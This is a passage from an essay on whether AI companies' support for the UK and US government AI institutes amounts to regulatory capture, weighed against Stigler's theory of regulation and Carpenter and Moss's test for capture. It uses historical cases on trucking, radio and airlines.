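# Does frontier AI companies' support for government AI institutes signal regulatory capture?

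## Government AI institutes and what it means for companies to back them

Government AI institutes are public bodies that test advanced AI models and develop ways to measure their capabilities, including how they could help someone cause harm. The best known are those of the United Kingdom and the United States, which both date from November 2023. They get access to new models through agreements with the companies that build them, and neither institute issues licences or can stop a release. Some of these companies have lobbied to keep the institutes open and funded.

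Critics call AI companies' support for government AI institutes a symptom of regulatory capture, which in ordinary use means that a regulator has come to serve the firms it oversees instead of the public. Scholars have stricter definitions that also cover what the industry intended and did. Others see the support as the backing any public body needs to keep its budget. Whether it is evidence of capture depends on what the institutes are, what the companies do for them, and how often companies do the same for agencies that have not been captured.

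### What the institutes are

The British government set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025; both names are abbreviated AISI. Its stated mission is to equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, and its staff also develop and test ways to reduce those risks. In July 2026 the Prime Minister moved it from the science department to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*). *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before their release, and counts similar bodies in ten other countries, including France and Japan.

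The British institute cannot make a company hand over a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe it as relying on the companies' goodwill, and *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, states that it "is not a regulator". The report adds that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see a model before release, that it will hear of an incident, or that anyone will act when its assessment of a model's safety differs from the company's. It lists ten gaps in British arrangements, including the lack of a statutory right of access to models and the lack of a power to restrict or halt their deployment. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, was still asking companies to be transparent at the end of November 2026, and offered them the institute's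 help with independent evaluation.

According to EA Crux Project's reference page *US AI Safety Institute*, the US government announced its AI Safety Institute in the same month as the British one. It put the institute in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that works on measurement and technical standards. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), following an executive order that, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

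According to NIST's home page for the institute, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the staff make voluntary agreements with developers, lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security (cyberattack, biological and chemical weapons), and help industry write voluntary standards. By May 2026 they had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models not yet released to the public, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

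None of this amounts to licensing. In June 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to design a voluntary framework through which developers could show the government their most capable models before release. Under section 3(c) of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, nothing in that part of the order authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. In November 2026, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced a bill that would make review before release compulsory. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, even that bill would have developers submit their models to the National Security Agency, not to the institute at NIST.

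The American institute also has less money and is less secure than its British counterpart. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British budget, according to the Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). It was created by executive decision and could be ended the same way, so its supporters in Congress have sought to establish it by law. A bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would do this passed the House science committee in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

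### How companies back them

Companies back the US institute most directly by writing to members of Congress, alone or through trade associations, to ask for funding or a law that would make it permanent. By August 2026 OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the institute more money and support, according to the Associated Press. A year earlier, Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, had credited lawmakers, industry groups and the public together with the survival of the institute's core mission. He did so in MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a statement from the group, while pressing Congress to give the institute more resources, so he had reason to describe its support as broad.

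Giving early access to models is a bigger commitment for a company than writing a letter. Developers let government staff test a model before its public release, and NIST reports that they frequently supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what the underlying model can do. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements of this kind with the US institute in May 2026. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed in October that the UK institute was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. An institute has little to do without access, so access is the most valuable thing a company can give it and the most damaging to withdraw.

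Staff also move between the companies and the institutes. The institutes recruit from a small pool, because people who know how to test a frontier model tend to have helped build one or could get a job doing so. Cavanaugh and Camilleri list among the British institute's successes that it has drawn leading technical people into government on salaries below those of the private sector. Recruits from a company bring skill, but they may also bring ties to old colleagues and the company's way of seeing the problem, and staff who hope to join a company have a reason to stay on good terms with it. Still, this is an odd kind of backing, because a company may not have wanted to lose a researcher to government.

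Public praise is the least demanding form of support. In October 2026 Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told the BBC that Britain was well placed to help lead work on AI safety guidelines. The remark committed Microsoft to nothing, and it praised the country more than the institute.

Some companies also help with the institutes' work. Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, built a chemistry test with the US institute and released it in October 2026. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the test has 600 questions on topics where the same knowledge could be used for good or harm, and Scale has already run about 30 frontier models on it. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, presented it as another tool the government could use to assess risk. It is such a tool, but a private firm helped decide what it measures.

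### Two readings of the same support

People who see capture suspect the companies' motives. A profit-seeking company has no obvious reason to support its own overseer, they reason, so if it lobbies for one, it must benefit. The institute might give the company's products official approval while requiring little of the company. It might also give politicians a reason not to pass binding laws, since testing is already under way.

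The US institute's stated purposes help this case. NIST calls it "industry's primary point of contact within the U.S. government", and its tasks include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The same language would suit a trade-promotion office. But the administration that wrote it objects to AI regulation on principle, and Trump opened his June order by refusing to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". Officials who believe that will write such a remit whether or not any company asks, so the wording is poor evidence of who influenced whom.

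The rival reading starts from how agencies survive. A legislature sets their budgets each year, and an agency backed by organised groups (which political scientists call its constituency) has a better chance of keeping its money and powers. The groups that know a small technical office exists are mostly those it deals with. The US institute is such an office, and its unstable leadership leaves it poorly placed to turn down support. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days, his replacement resigned after a few months, and in November the post still had no permanent holder.

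Companies can also support the institutes without a corrupt motive. Government testers can draw on classified knowledge of weapons that a private laboratory lacks. Gottheimer argued that outside testing organisations lack both the capacity and the security clearances to replace a government review. A credible outside check may reassure customers, and a disaster at one company would hurt the others. In each case, both the company and the public gain from the institute's work. Someone who holds the constituency reading can therefore accept that the companies are acting out of self-interest and still deny that this is regulatory capture.

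### When support counts as evidence

People who think the institutes are captured and people who don't would both expect to see the letters, the early access, the shared staff and the praise, so these are hard to use as proof. An observation is evidence of capture only if it is more likely when an agency is captured than when it is not, and its strength depends on how much more likely.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose that 20 of every 100 agencies are captured, and that companies support 90% of the captured agencies and 80% of the others. Companies then support 18 captured agencies and 64 uncaptured ones, or 82 in total. Learning only that companies support a given agency therefore raises the probability that it is captured from 20% to about 22% (18 in 82).

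Now take some other sign, which appears in 50% of captured agencies and only 10% of uncaptured ones. Ten captured agencies show it and eight uncaptured ones do. The probability of capture for an agency with this sign is 10 in 18, or about 56%. The second sign is less common among captured agencies than company support is, and it is far better evidence, because it is rare elsewhere. The general rule is a form of Bayes' theorem:

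odds after = odds before × (share of captured agencies with the sign ÷ share of uncaptured agencies with the sign)

In the example, the odds start at 1 to 4. Company support multiplies them by 90/80, or 1.125, and the other sign multiplies them by 5.

Combining several forms of support adds little evidence of capture. If letters, access, staff moves and praise each had a likelihood ratio of 1.125 and were independent, all four together would raise the probability of capture from 20% to about 29%. The true figure would be lower because they are not independent: a company that already shares its models with an institute is more likely to praise it too.

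The assumption that matters most is that companies support 80% of uncaptured agencies. A critic could reply that companies usually fight the agencies that oversee them, so support for an uncaptured agency is unusual. If companies supported only 20% of uncaptured agencies, seeing them support an agency would raise the probability of capture from 20% to about 53%. The disagreement is therefore largely about how often firms have historically backed agencies that did not serve them at the public's expense.

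There would be stronger evidence of capture than support alone if a company lobbied for an institute's budget but against every proposal to give it powers, or if an institute buried a bad result after a company complained. The closest thing to such evidence in 2026 is ambiguous. The US institute stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. The Associated Press found critics who worried that findings could be altered or muted in deference to the technology industry. But two former officials, speaking anonymously, also told the AP that the institute's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Political control could explain the silence without any company's involvement.

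### A theory of regulation and a body that does not regulate

Scholars developed the idea of capture for agencies that set prices, grant licences or decide who may enter a market. The AI institutes do none of these things. A large developer cannot use either institute to shut out a smaller one, because the smaller one can release a model without an institute's permission. The institutes also have no binding rules that a developer could persuade them to relax.

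A company could still turn an institute's work to its advantage. Governments learn much of what they know about frontier models from these tests, so a company that influenced the tests would also influence what ministers believe. Legislators may later copy a voluntary standard into law, making it compulsory. And ministers have less reason to bring forward a bill if an existing testing arrangement seems to work. In that last case, the harm would be the absence of a law, which is much harder to find in the record than a licence given to the wrong firm.

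The lack of legal powers also gives the companies leverage that regulated firms usually do not have. A bank cannot refuse its supervisors entry because it disliked their last report, but an AI developer could stop sending its models to the British institute for that reason, and the institute would have no legal means of getting them.

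## Truck weight limits in the 1930s and Stigler's theory of regulation

George Stigler's 1971 paper *The theory of economic regulation* is the classic academic statement of the suspicion that a company backs its own overseer only for gain. Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, wrote that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry" and is designed and run mainly in that industry's interests. He was arguing against the view, then common among economists, that governments regulate to correct markets that work badly. He never used the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, but scholars have cited him for the idea ever since. His theory also predicts which favours an industry will ask for.

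### From coercion to control of entry

Stigler starts from the government's coercive power to tax people and give firms orders without their consent, which no private company may lawfully do. An industry that can direct this power can raise its profits, and he describes four ways to do it.

The simplest favour an industry can seek from government is a subsidy. American merchant shipping received almost $3 billion in subsidies between the Second World War and the time Stigler wrote. An industry can also ask the government to control entry by deciding who may do business in it. Interstate truckers needed a federal licence from the mid-1930s. The number of licensed carriers fell from about 25,600 in 1940 to about 16,000 in 1967, although the freight they hauled had grown enormously and would-be carriers were filing more than 5,000 applications a year. A third kind of favour is action against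 substitutes, as when butter producers want the state to suppress margarine. The fourth is price-fixing by the government, which helps an industry with many firms because each is tempted to undercut any price they agree on.

Of these, Stigler expected industries to seek control of entry above all, and he used oil to explain why. From 1959 the US government limited imports of foreign oil and divided the import rights among refiners. Stigler estimated that this cost consumers at least $5 billion a year in higher prices, and thought the industry would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash. He believed it did not ask for cash because existing refiners would have had to share it with every new refiner that set up to collect it.

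Richard Posner (1974), in *Theories of Economic Regulation*, objected that a government could limit the payment to firms that already existed on a given date. This is a fair reply to the oil example, but it weakens Stigler's general claim less. A closed list of recipients also denies newcomers a benefit, and Stigler had allowed that an industry might take cash if it could find an acceptable way to limit who received it.

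### Why a small group can outvote a large one

An industry is nearly always outnumbered by the people who pay for its favours, so Stigler had to explain why voters put up with those favours. The oil policy's cost of $5 billion a year came to about $25 for each of some 200 million Americans. Hardly anyone would study oil policy to save $25, but a refiner had every reason to. Voters also can't choose policies one at a time. They elect a representative who decides on hundreds of questions, and most voters will never know how that person voted on oil.

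Political parties need votes and resources, and an industry can supply both through campaign contributions, fund-raising, jobs for party workers and its members' votes. If a legislator refuses favours to ten large industries, each will back a well-funded campaign for a more obliging successor, while the public that gained from the refusals will barely have noticed them.

The number of firms in an industry also matters. Any firm benefits from a favourable law whether or not it helped pay for the lobbying, so each is tempted to leave the expense to others (the free-rider problem). Stigler conjectured that concentrated industries could put more resources into lobbying. But he thought the smallest industries could not meet the political costs unless they had some special advantage, such as dominating a thinly populated district.

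### What the truck study found

Stigler's main test of his theory used state limits on the size and weight of trucks, which every state had by the early 1930s. Better engines and roads in the 1920s had let trucks carry freight between cities in competition with the railroads. He expected three things to determine how strict a state's limits were. Farmers who owned trucks would push for generous limits. Railroads would push for tight ones, especially where their average haul was short, because trucks competed best over short distances. And the public would tolerate heavier trucks where the roads were good enough to bear them.

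He then estimated the following equation across the states, with weight limits in thousands of pounds:

weight limit = a + b × (farm trucks) + c × (average rail haul) + d × (road quality)

| | Four-wheel trucks | Six-wheel trucks |
|---|---|---|
| Number of states | 48 | 46 |
| Constant (a) | 12.28 (t = 4.87) | 10.34 (t = 1.57) |
| Trucks on farms per 1,000 farm workers (b) | 0.0336 (t = 3.99) | 0.0437 (t = 2.01) |
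| Average rail haul in miles (c) | 0.0287 (t = 2.77) | 0.0788 (t = 2.97) |
| Percentage of roads with a high-quality surface (d) | 0.2641 (t ≈ 3.0) | 0.2528 (t = 1.15) |
| Share of variation explained (R²) | 0.502 | 0.243 |

The t value is the coefficient divided by its standard error, and researchers usually treat a value above about 2 as unlikely to be due to chance. The coefficient of 0.0287 on rail haul means that, among states alike in farm trucks and roads, each extra mile of average haul was associated with a four-wheel limit about 29 pounds higher.

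Vermont and Wyoming are a good example because they had almost the same number of trucks per 1,000 farm workers (132 and 133) and very few high-quality roads. The average rail haul was 110 miles in Vermont and 287 in Wyoming. Multiplying the 177-mile difference by 0.0287 gives a predicted limit about 5,100 pounds higher in Wyoming. The actual limits were 20,000 pounds in Vermont and 27,000 in Wyoming.

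The three factors account for half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks, which is a good fit for such a simple model. The fit for six-wheel trucks is much poorer. Stigler wrote that all three factors were statistically significant, but road quality was not significant for six-wheel trucks, with a t value of 1.15.

Stigler's most direct evidence of the railroads' influence comes from two state laws rather than his regression. Texas and Louisiana limited a truck to a payload of 7,000 pounds if it served two or more railroad stations, but allowed 14,000 pounds if it served only one. Only the trucks that ran between stations competed with trains, and it is hard to think of a reason related to road damage for halving their load.

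Truckers had to obey the weight limits, while railroads gained from them and truck-owning farmers pushed for looser ones. Taken literally, Stigler's statement that regulation is "acquired by the industry" doesn't describe his own best case, because the interests of two other industries, railroads and farming, shaped the rules on trucking.

### Population density and other objections

Carrigan and Coglianese credit the political scientist Daniel Carpenter with a serious rival explanation for the regression's results. States with long rail hauls may have had few people. Goods must travel further to reach a scattered population, and a heavy truck endangers fewer people on an empty road. A legislature that cared only about the public might therefore have set generous limits in the same states where Stigler expected weak opposition from railroads. Vermont and Wyoming fit this explanation as well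 as they fit Stigler's, since Wyoming was far emptier. Stigler could have tested the rival explanation by adding population density to his equation, but he did not. Density cannot explain the Texas and Louisiana laws, however, because their limits depended on the number of railroad stations.

His second test gave weaker results. Licensing restricts entry to an occupation, so he expected politically stronger occupations to obtain it earlier. For each of 11 occupations, including barbers and veterinarians, he regressed the year a state first licensed it on the occupation's share of the state's workforce and the fraction of its members living in large cities, where they could organise more easily.

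Stigler called his licensing results "not robust". He counted nine statistically significant coefficients out of 22, all with the sign he expected, but many of the others had the opposite sign. The share of variation explained ranged from under 1% for embalmers to 33% for veterinarians. When he pooled the occupations, concentration in cities was still statistically significant (t = 4.00), but size was not (t = 0.59). Some of the weakness may come from crude data. For example, he used the number of barbers in 1930, although 14 states had licensed them by 1910.

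Even a strong result would have had another possible explanation. Carrigan and Coglianese note that licensing may protect customers who cannot judge quality for themselves. If so, well-meaning states with the most practitioners and customers in an occupation would be the first to license it.

Posner knew of three studies that tested Stigler's theory rather than the looser idea that interest groups influence policy, and he thought that only the truck study clearly supported it. He also complained that researchers chose industries that looked captured before anyone had studied them closely, though he exempted the truck study from this charge. He was more worried that the theory could fit almost any outcome, since favourable rules can be explained by ease of organising when the industry is concentrated and by votes when it has thousands of firms.

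### Stigler's own limits, and Peltzman's extension

Stigler did not believe that industries get everything they want from regulation. Legal procedure takes time and money. He cited a finding that federal review made natural gas sold across state lines 5% to 6% more expensive than gas sold within a state. Outsiders also gain a say, as when small towns prevent a railroad from closing an unprofitable line.

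The limit most relevant to AI is that politics redistributes influence inside an industry. A firm's influence in a market depends on its share of output, but small firms count for more in a legislature. Stigler offered oil import quotas as evidence. In the second half of 1959, the smallest refineries (up to 10,000 barrels a day) received quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed. The figure fell steadily with size, to 3.8% for refineries of 300,000 barrels or more, a sliding scale that large refiners would not have chosen.

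Posner doubted the reasoning because votes belong to people, not firms. If a large refiner employs as many people per barrel as a small one, it is not obvious why the small one should have more political influence per barrel. The quota scale did exist, whatever explains it.

Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, turned these qualifications into a more general model in 1976. His regulator serves no single master and seeks the most political support available from all the groups with a stake. Suppose the regulator sets a price *p*, and support *M* depends on that price and on the industry's profit π. Support falls when the price rises, because consumers dislike it, and rises with profit. The best price for the regulator satisfies

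∂M/∂p + (∂M/∂π) × (dπ/dp) = 0

The first term is negative, so the second must be positive, which means a slightly higher price than the one the regulator chooses would still raise profit. Profit stops rising at the monopoly price, so the regulator always sets a lower one. How much lower depends on how much political opposition consumers can mount. In this model, even a very influential industry doesn't get everything it wants. Peltzman recalled in Chicago Booth Review (1993) that Stigler came to accept this more general version.

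Peltzman pointed to a different gap in a 2021 essay for ProMarket. He argued that industries often, and perhaps mainly, oppose new regulation when a government first proposes it, as they did with the labour reforms of the 1930s and the social regulation of the 1970s. Their influence appears later, in how the agency runs. On this view, Stigler's theory is better at explaining how agencies operate than how they come to be created.

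In 1971 Peltzman sat on a federal committee that wanted more competition between trucks and railroads. By then truckers and their unionised workers were the main beneficiaries of federal transport regulation, and the largest railroad had gone bankrupt. Gerald Ford, who led the Republicans in the House, told the committee that too many members of Congress had truckers and a union branch in their districts, and he blocked the plan. As president in 1975 Ford revived it, and within a few years Congress had enacted the whole agenda. Between the 1930s and the 1970s, the advantage in freight regulation passed from railroads to truckers, who lost it once inflation and railroad losses had made the old rules harder to defend.

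### What the theory predicts about AI companies

Stigler's theory predicts that the largest AI developers will want to keep out new companies that could match their models at lower cost. It also predicts that they will want rules against open-weight models, a close substitute that anyone can download and run without paying the developer for each use.

A sign of capture would be a legally binding rule that costs a newcomer more, relative to its size, than an established firm. A compulsory licence to train or release powerful models would fit, as would a required safety test with a high fixed cost. A $5 million test is trivial for a company with $20 billion in revenue but ruinous for one with $10 million. Carrigan and Coglianese also include grandfather clauses, because exempting existing firms from a rule raises the relative costs of new ones. For open-weight models, the equivalent would be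 a ban on publishing the weights of models above some level of capability.

Funding for a voluntary testing institute fits these predictions poorly. Stigler's argument starts from the state's power to coerce, which the institutes lack. Their services also resemble the subsidies he thought industries avoid, since a new rival could ask for the same tests. A company that followed his logic would put little effort into supporting an institute unless it expected the institute to gain the power to approve or block models. In that case, the company would care a great deal about how the approval rules were written.

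As with the oil quotas, legislators tend to favour small firms, so a bill that began as a barrier to entry may end with an exemption for small developers. A company's requests for the early drafts are therefore better evidence of its aims than the final law. Pressure for regulation may also come from outside the industry, as it did with trucks. Lawyers or doctors, who already hold licences, would gain from rules that stop AI systems from doing their work.

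The population-density problem also arises here. A rule that applies only to the most capable models might protect incumbents, or it might apply to those models because they are the most dangerous, and the threshold could be the same either way. A provision like the Texas station rule, which favoured particular firms and had no plausible safety purpose, would be far better evidence of what the companies wanted. An exemption for models already on sale, however dangerous they were, would be nearly as good.

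## Radio, airlines and Carpenter and Moss's test for capture

*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), edited by the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian of economic policy David Moss, sets out what a person must show before calling an agency captured. The book followed the financial crisis of 2007–2009, which many commentators blamed on captured regulators with little evidence. Carpenter and Moss reject Stigler's method of working out what a regulation was for by seeing who gained from it. Stigler wrote in 1975 that "the truly intended effects should be deduced from the actual effects". Carpenter and Moss's test is useful for the AI institutes because the charge of capture against them rests heavily on who gains.

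### What counts as proof

Carpenter and Moss define capture as the process (or its result) by which an industry, through its own "intent and action", turns regulation "consistently or repeatedly" away from the public interest and toward the industry's interest. This can happen in the law or in how officials apply it. A single favour to one firm isn't enough. Carpenter and Moss refer to the regulated industry for convenience, but accept that a trade union or campaign group could also capture an agency.

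Someone who alleges capture has to supply three things:

- a defeasible model of the public interest, meaning an account of what the public needs from the regulation that critics could show to be wrong
- a shift in policy away from that public interest and toward the interest of the industry
- action and intent by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift

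Carpenter and Moss let researchers choose their own account of the public interest, as long as they defend it so that others can challenge it. A researcher might base the account on the repeated choices of voters and their representatives, or on an economist's estimate of costs and benefits. Defining the public interest as "whatever the industry opposes" would not meet this requirement, because no evidence could count against it.

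Benefit to the industry is not enough to show capture, because it can have many other causes. Officials may have made a mistake or drifted from their purpose, or a rule that serves everyone may also help the firms. The economist Roger Noll pointed out that every regulation moves income from some people to others, so anyone who looks for winners will find them. Carpenter (2013), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, notes that policy may also follow an industry's wishes because the industry and the public want the same thing. His earlier work on drug approval showed that large firms can gain from a regulator they have not captured.

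In 1992, for example, the economist W. Kip Viscusi observed that large textile firms had stopped asking for changes to the federal limits on cotton dust once they complied with them. He presumed that the firms now valued the cost of compliance as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that the limits might have lasted because of inertia, the many vetoes in American lawmaking, or public support. They compare the motive Viscusi found to learning that a murdered man had quarrelled with his son a few days earlier, which would justify questioning the son but not convicting him.

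By this standard, a company's letter asking Congress to fund an AI institute shows action and perhaps intent. It doesn't show that policy changed or that the change harmed the public. A critic still has to say what kind of institute the public needed and show that company pressure produced a different one. Carpenter and Moss admit that such a strict standard will make researchers miss some real cases of capture. They accept this because they think false alarms are now far more common than missed cases.

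### The radio band in 1927

The Federal Radio Commission took charge of American broadcasting in March 1927, after months of disorder. In July 1926 it had become clear that the Commerce Department, which had been assigning frequencies, had no legal power to do so. Stations then moved to whatever frequency they liked, including some reserved for Canada. In its annual report, the Federal Radio Commission (1927) described its problem as placing 732 stations on 89 wavelengths, about eight to each. The Commission could have relieved the crowding by widening the band of frequencies open to broadcasters, but it refused.

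Economists, most notably Thomas Hazlett, came to see this refusal as a classic case of capture. Moss and Decker's *Rethinking the Role of History in Law & Economics* gives the standard account, in which stations already on the air opposed a wider band because it would bring competition, and prevailed. That account closely fits Stigler's prediction about control of entry.

Decker and Moss (2013), in *Capturing History*, reexamined the historical record and found that almost everyone with a stake in radio had a reason to keep the band as it was. Listeners had bought sets built for it, manufacturers did not want those sets to become obsolete, engineers feared interference from the new channels, and amateurs expected to lose frequencies to commercial stations. The broadcasters, the supposed captors, were split, and some were the strongest supporters of a wider band. Hazlett had relied heavily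 on one magazine, *Radio Broadcast*. Moss and Carpenter, in the book's closing chapter, *Conclusion*, described the evidence for capture in this episode as "essentially zero".

The Commission's report partly supports them. The Commission held four days of public hearings and recorded "united opposition" from the radio industry, engineers and scientists to widening the band. Speakers included representatives of the broadcasters' association, General Electric, the amateurs' league, the Chicago Federation of Labor and the American Civil Liberties Union. But the Commission was justifying its own decision, and most of the speakers it named came from companies, trade associations or engineering. A united industry could also have captured a regulator. The split among broadcasters is better evidence against capture, because it is hard to prove the intent of a group that couldn't agree on what it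 wanted.

Decker and Moss also warn of circular reasoning. A historian who follows Stigler's advice sees that existing stations gained from the refusal and infers that they caused it. Another scholar then cites the episode as evidence for Stigler's theory, although the theory was the only basis for linking the gain to the decision.

Moss helped write both the test and the chapter in which a famous case fails it, so he had some stake in the result. A critic could answer him with a document showing that broadcasters pressed the Commission in private. Hazlett also makes a broader argument that the evidence about the band doesn't settle. In his account, as summarised by the Hoover Institution, the Commerce Department had already found a way to recognise stations' property rights in the early 1920s, so chaos did not make a commission necessary. If he is right, the new system may have harmed the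 public even if no one captured it.

### The airlines and their Board

Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board comes closest to meeting their full standard. The Board decided which airlines could fly between American states, and Stigler complained in 1971 that it had not allowed a single new trunk airline since 1938. Critics had a clear model of the public interest, in which passengers should get the fares and choice that competition would give them. The model would have failed if fares had risen once the government stopped controlling entry, but Wallach's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of the book, reports a consensus that the public gained.

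The case for capture is weakest on whether the airlines caused the policy. At a Senate hearing in February 1975, Donald Baker, an antitrust official at the Justice Department, said that regulatory agencies had "generally been influenced heavily by the people they were supposed to regulate". Many people shared his view, but he was speaking of agencies in general and arguing for a new statute, so his remark is not evidence that any airline obtained any particular decision. Carpenter and Moss suspect that people interpret the case in light of the Board's later abolition, and they call the proof of industry causation "elusive".

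Better proof might be letters in which airlines asked the Board to reject a newcomer, a staff paper recommending the newcomer, and a Board vote to reject it. Even that would show the airlines' influence on only one decision, and the definition requires a consistent pattern.

The way the old controls ended also counts against the view that the industry ran the Board. Wallach draws on Martha Derthick and Paul Quirk's history *The Politics of Deregulation* (1985). In their account, the heads of the commissions regulating airlines, trucking and telephones came to accept the criticism and began the reforms themselves. Congress followed, and the industries put up surprisingly little resistance. Firms with a tight hold on their regulator would probably have fought harder, though the industries' hold may have been stronger in earlier decades.

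### How much harm capture does

An agency can be partly captured and still do more good than harm. Carpenter and Moss therefore separate weak capture from strong capture by asking what the public has left. Let B be the benefits of a regulation, K its costs, and C the loss that capture causes, either by cutting the benefits or by adding to the costs. Let η (the Greek letter eta) be the smallest net benefit that makes the regulation worth having. Capture is strong when

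B − K − C < η

and weak when the left-hand side is at or above η. The dividing line therefore falls where C equals B − K − η. These invented cases all set η at 0:

| Benefits (B) | Costs (K) | Capture loss (C) | What is left | Capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 25 | 35 | Weak |
| 100 | 40 | 70 | −10 | Strong |
| 500 | 40 | 300 | 160 | Weak |
| 45 | 40 | 10 | −5 | Strong |

If a regulation has benefits of 100 and costs of 40, capture is strong once the public loses more than 60 to it. The last two rows are less intuitive. An industry that destroys 300 of a regulation's 500 in benefits has a great deal of influence, but the public is still better off with the regulation than without it. A loss of only 10 is enough to make a barely worthwhile regulation worse than none. Moss and Carpenter expect large capture losses and strong capture to usually occur together, and they suspect that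 both are rare.

The remedy depends on whether capture is strong or weak. If it is strong, the government should abolish the regulation or replace it and the agency that runs it. If it is weak, the regulation still provides a net gain, so repairing it makes more sense than abolishing it. Carpenter and Moss complain that Stigler and many later scholars went straight from finding capture to recommending deregulation.

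The inequality is a sketch, presented without measurements of its terms for any agency, but it is still useful for judging the US AI institute. The institute's budget is so small that even modestly useful tests would cover K, and the public would probably still benefit if companies influenced a few of them. But if the institute also gives politicians an excuse to put off a binding law, C includes the value of that missing law, which could be many times the budget.

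### Entry-barrier, corrosive and cultural capture

Stigler had entry-barrier capture in mind, in which established firms use rules to keep rivals out. Carpenter and Moss add corrosive capture, in which firms get regulation that is weaker, narrower or less strictly enforced than the legislature intended or the public interest requires. An agency might stop using its own powers or prevent others from using theirs. In the 1990s and early 2000s two federal agencies, the Office of Thrift Supervision and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, ruled that state mortgage laws did not bind the lenders they supervised. Banks could also choose the legal form that put them under the most lenient supervisor. Carpenter and Moss treat such cases as plausible but unproven examples of corrosive capture.

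Carpenter and Moss think corrosive capture is now probably the much more common kind, mainly because regulation has changed. The older agencies each governed one industry and often controlled who could enter it. Since the 1970s, health, safety and environmental rules have come to matter more, and most firms experience these as costs. Firms also unite more easily against a rule than in favour of a barrier to entry, because every firm saves money when a costly rule is removed, while a barrier helps some firms at the expense of others.

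What looks like obvious corrosive capture may have another explanation. Investigators had documented bribery and lavish gifts from oil companies at the Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling before the Deepwater Horizon spill of 2010. Yet Christopher Carrigan's chapter of the book traces the agency's eagerness to open new waters to drilling largely to voters and legislators who wanted more energy. He doesn't deny that the companies had influence, but he shows that the agency would have faced strong pressure to favour production without it. The US AI institute is similarly hard to judge, because the administration that runs it dislikes AI regulation for reasons of its own.

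In cultural capture, officials come to share the industry's view of the world without being bribed. In his chapter on the subject, James Kwak suggests that regulators identify with the people they regulate, defer to high-status executives, and avoid conflict with people they see often. This could easily happen in an AI institute that recruits from the companies it tests. But as with other kinds of capture, Carpenter and Moss require proof that the firms set out to shape how officials think and that the public is worse off as a result. A researcher keeping her old opinions after moving from an AI company to an institute would not meet that standard. Kwak accepts that what he describes may not meet Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture.

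### Safeguards

Moss and Carpenter believe that American agencies already resist capture better than their critics suppose. Agencies must publish draft rules and invite comments, which lets consumer groups and journalists see what the industry is asking for. Courts can strike down a rule that has no reasoned basis. The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs compares the costs and benefits of rules across government. Press coverage can help a diffuse public beat an organised industry. In 1980, for example, after the scandal at Love Canal, Congress passed the Superfund law on toxic waste over the chemical industry's objections.

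The book's contributors suggest going further:

- give consumers a formal representative in the regulatory process, or give that role to independent groups
- build up scientific expertise inside agencies, with careers that don't depend on the industry, and consult outside academics
- appoint "devil's advocates" within agencies to argue against the prevailing view
- draw on state and local officials, whose comments on federal rules can offset those of business
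- have the White House office review an agency's failures to act, and look again at old rules
- let more people challenge agencies in court, including over inaction

Some scholars also recommend dividing oversight among several regulators, so that a firm must win over more than one. Moss and Carpenter are cautious about this. Nolan McCarty's chapter concerns industries so complex that officials depend on firms for information, and splitting a small pool of experts between agencies could make that dependence worse. McCarty also finds that the public may do better with an agency that relies on industry knowledge than with a ban or no regulation.

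The AI institutes make no binding rules, so the procedures for comment and court review hardly apply to them. Engstrom, in *Corralling Capture*, argues that rulemaking is the part of government best protected from capture. He worries more about small, case-by-case decisions, such as whether to prosecute a firm. His example is the Justice Department's choice of which whistleblower suits to join. Even the department's overseers in Congress could not see those choices as a whole until he built a dataset. An institute's private test of an unreleased model is more like those decisions than a published rule. Independent expertise is therefore the safeguard that suits the institutes best, but it is hard to find because most of the experts work for the companies.

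### Objections and replies

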